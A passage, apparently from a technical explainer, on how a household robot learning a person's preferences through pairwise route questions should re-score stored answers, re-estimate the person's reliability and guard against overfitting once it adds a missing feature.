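Re-scoring restores the robot's uncertainty about which distance matters but doesn't resolve it, because the old questions never separated the two distances. Information gain now favours a pair that does. If the person picks the route that is farther from them and nearer to the laptop, the robot's belief in the true combination rises to 73%. Without re-scoring, it would be 3%, and the robot would need several more answers to correct its mistake.

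The old questions need no correction, even though the robot chose them with a worse model, because the choice of questions still cancels, as argued earlier.

Re-scoring is possible only if the robot has stored the complete routes and scenes along with the answers. The old feature differences are not enough, because the new feature may depend on where the person was sitting or how full the cup was. PreferenceEKF would need a separate record, because it discards each answer after using it once.

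Once the robot has the missing feature, it should also re-estimate the person's reliability. Without the feature, many sensible choices may have looked like mistakes, and a robot that estimates situational confidence may have given the person's answers very little weight. If it kept that low estimate, it would continue to discount the answers even after it could interpret them.

Finally, if the robot trains a network to explain 70 choices and then counts the same 70 as fresh evidence for the network's weight, it will be too confident in a feature that may only fit their noise. Katz and colleagues guarded against this by using 30 other answers to choose between networks and 75 more to test them. A household robot with a few dozen answers can't set that many aside, so it should begin with a cautious weight on the new feature and check whether the feature predicts the answers to its next questions.
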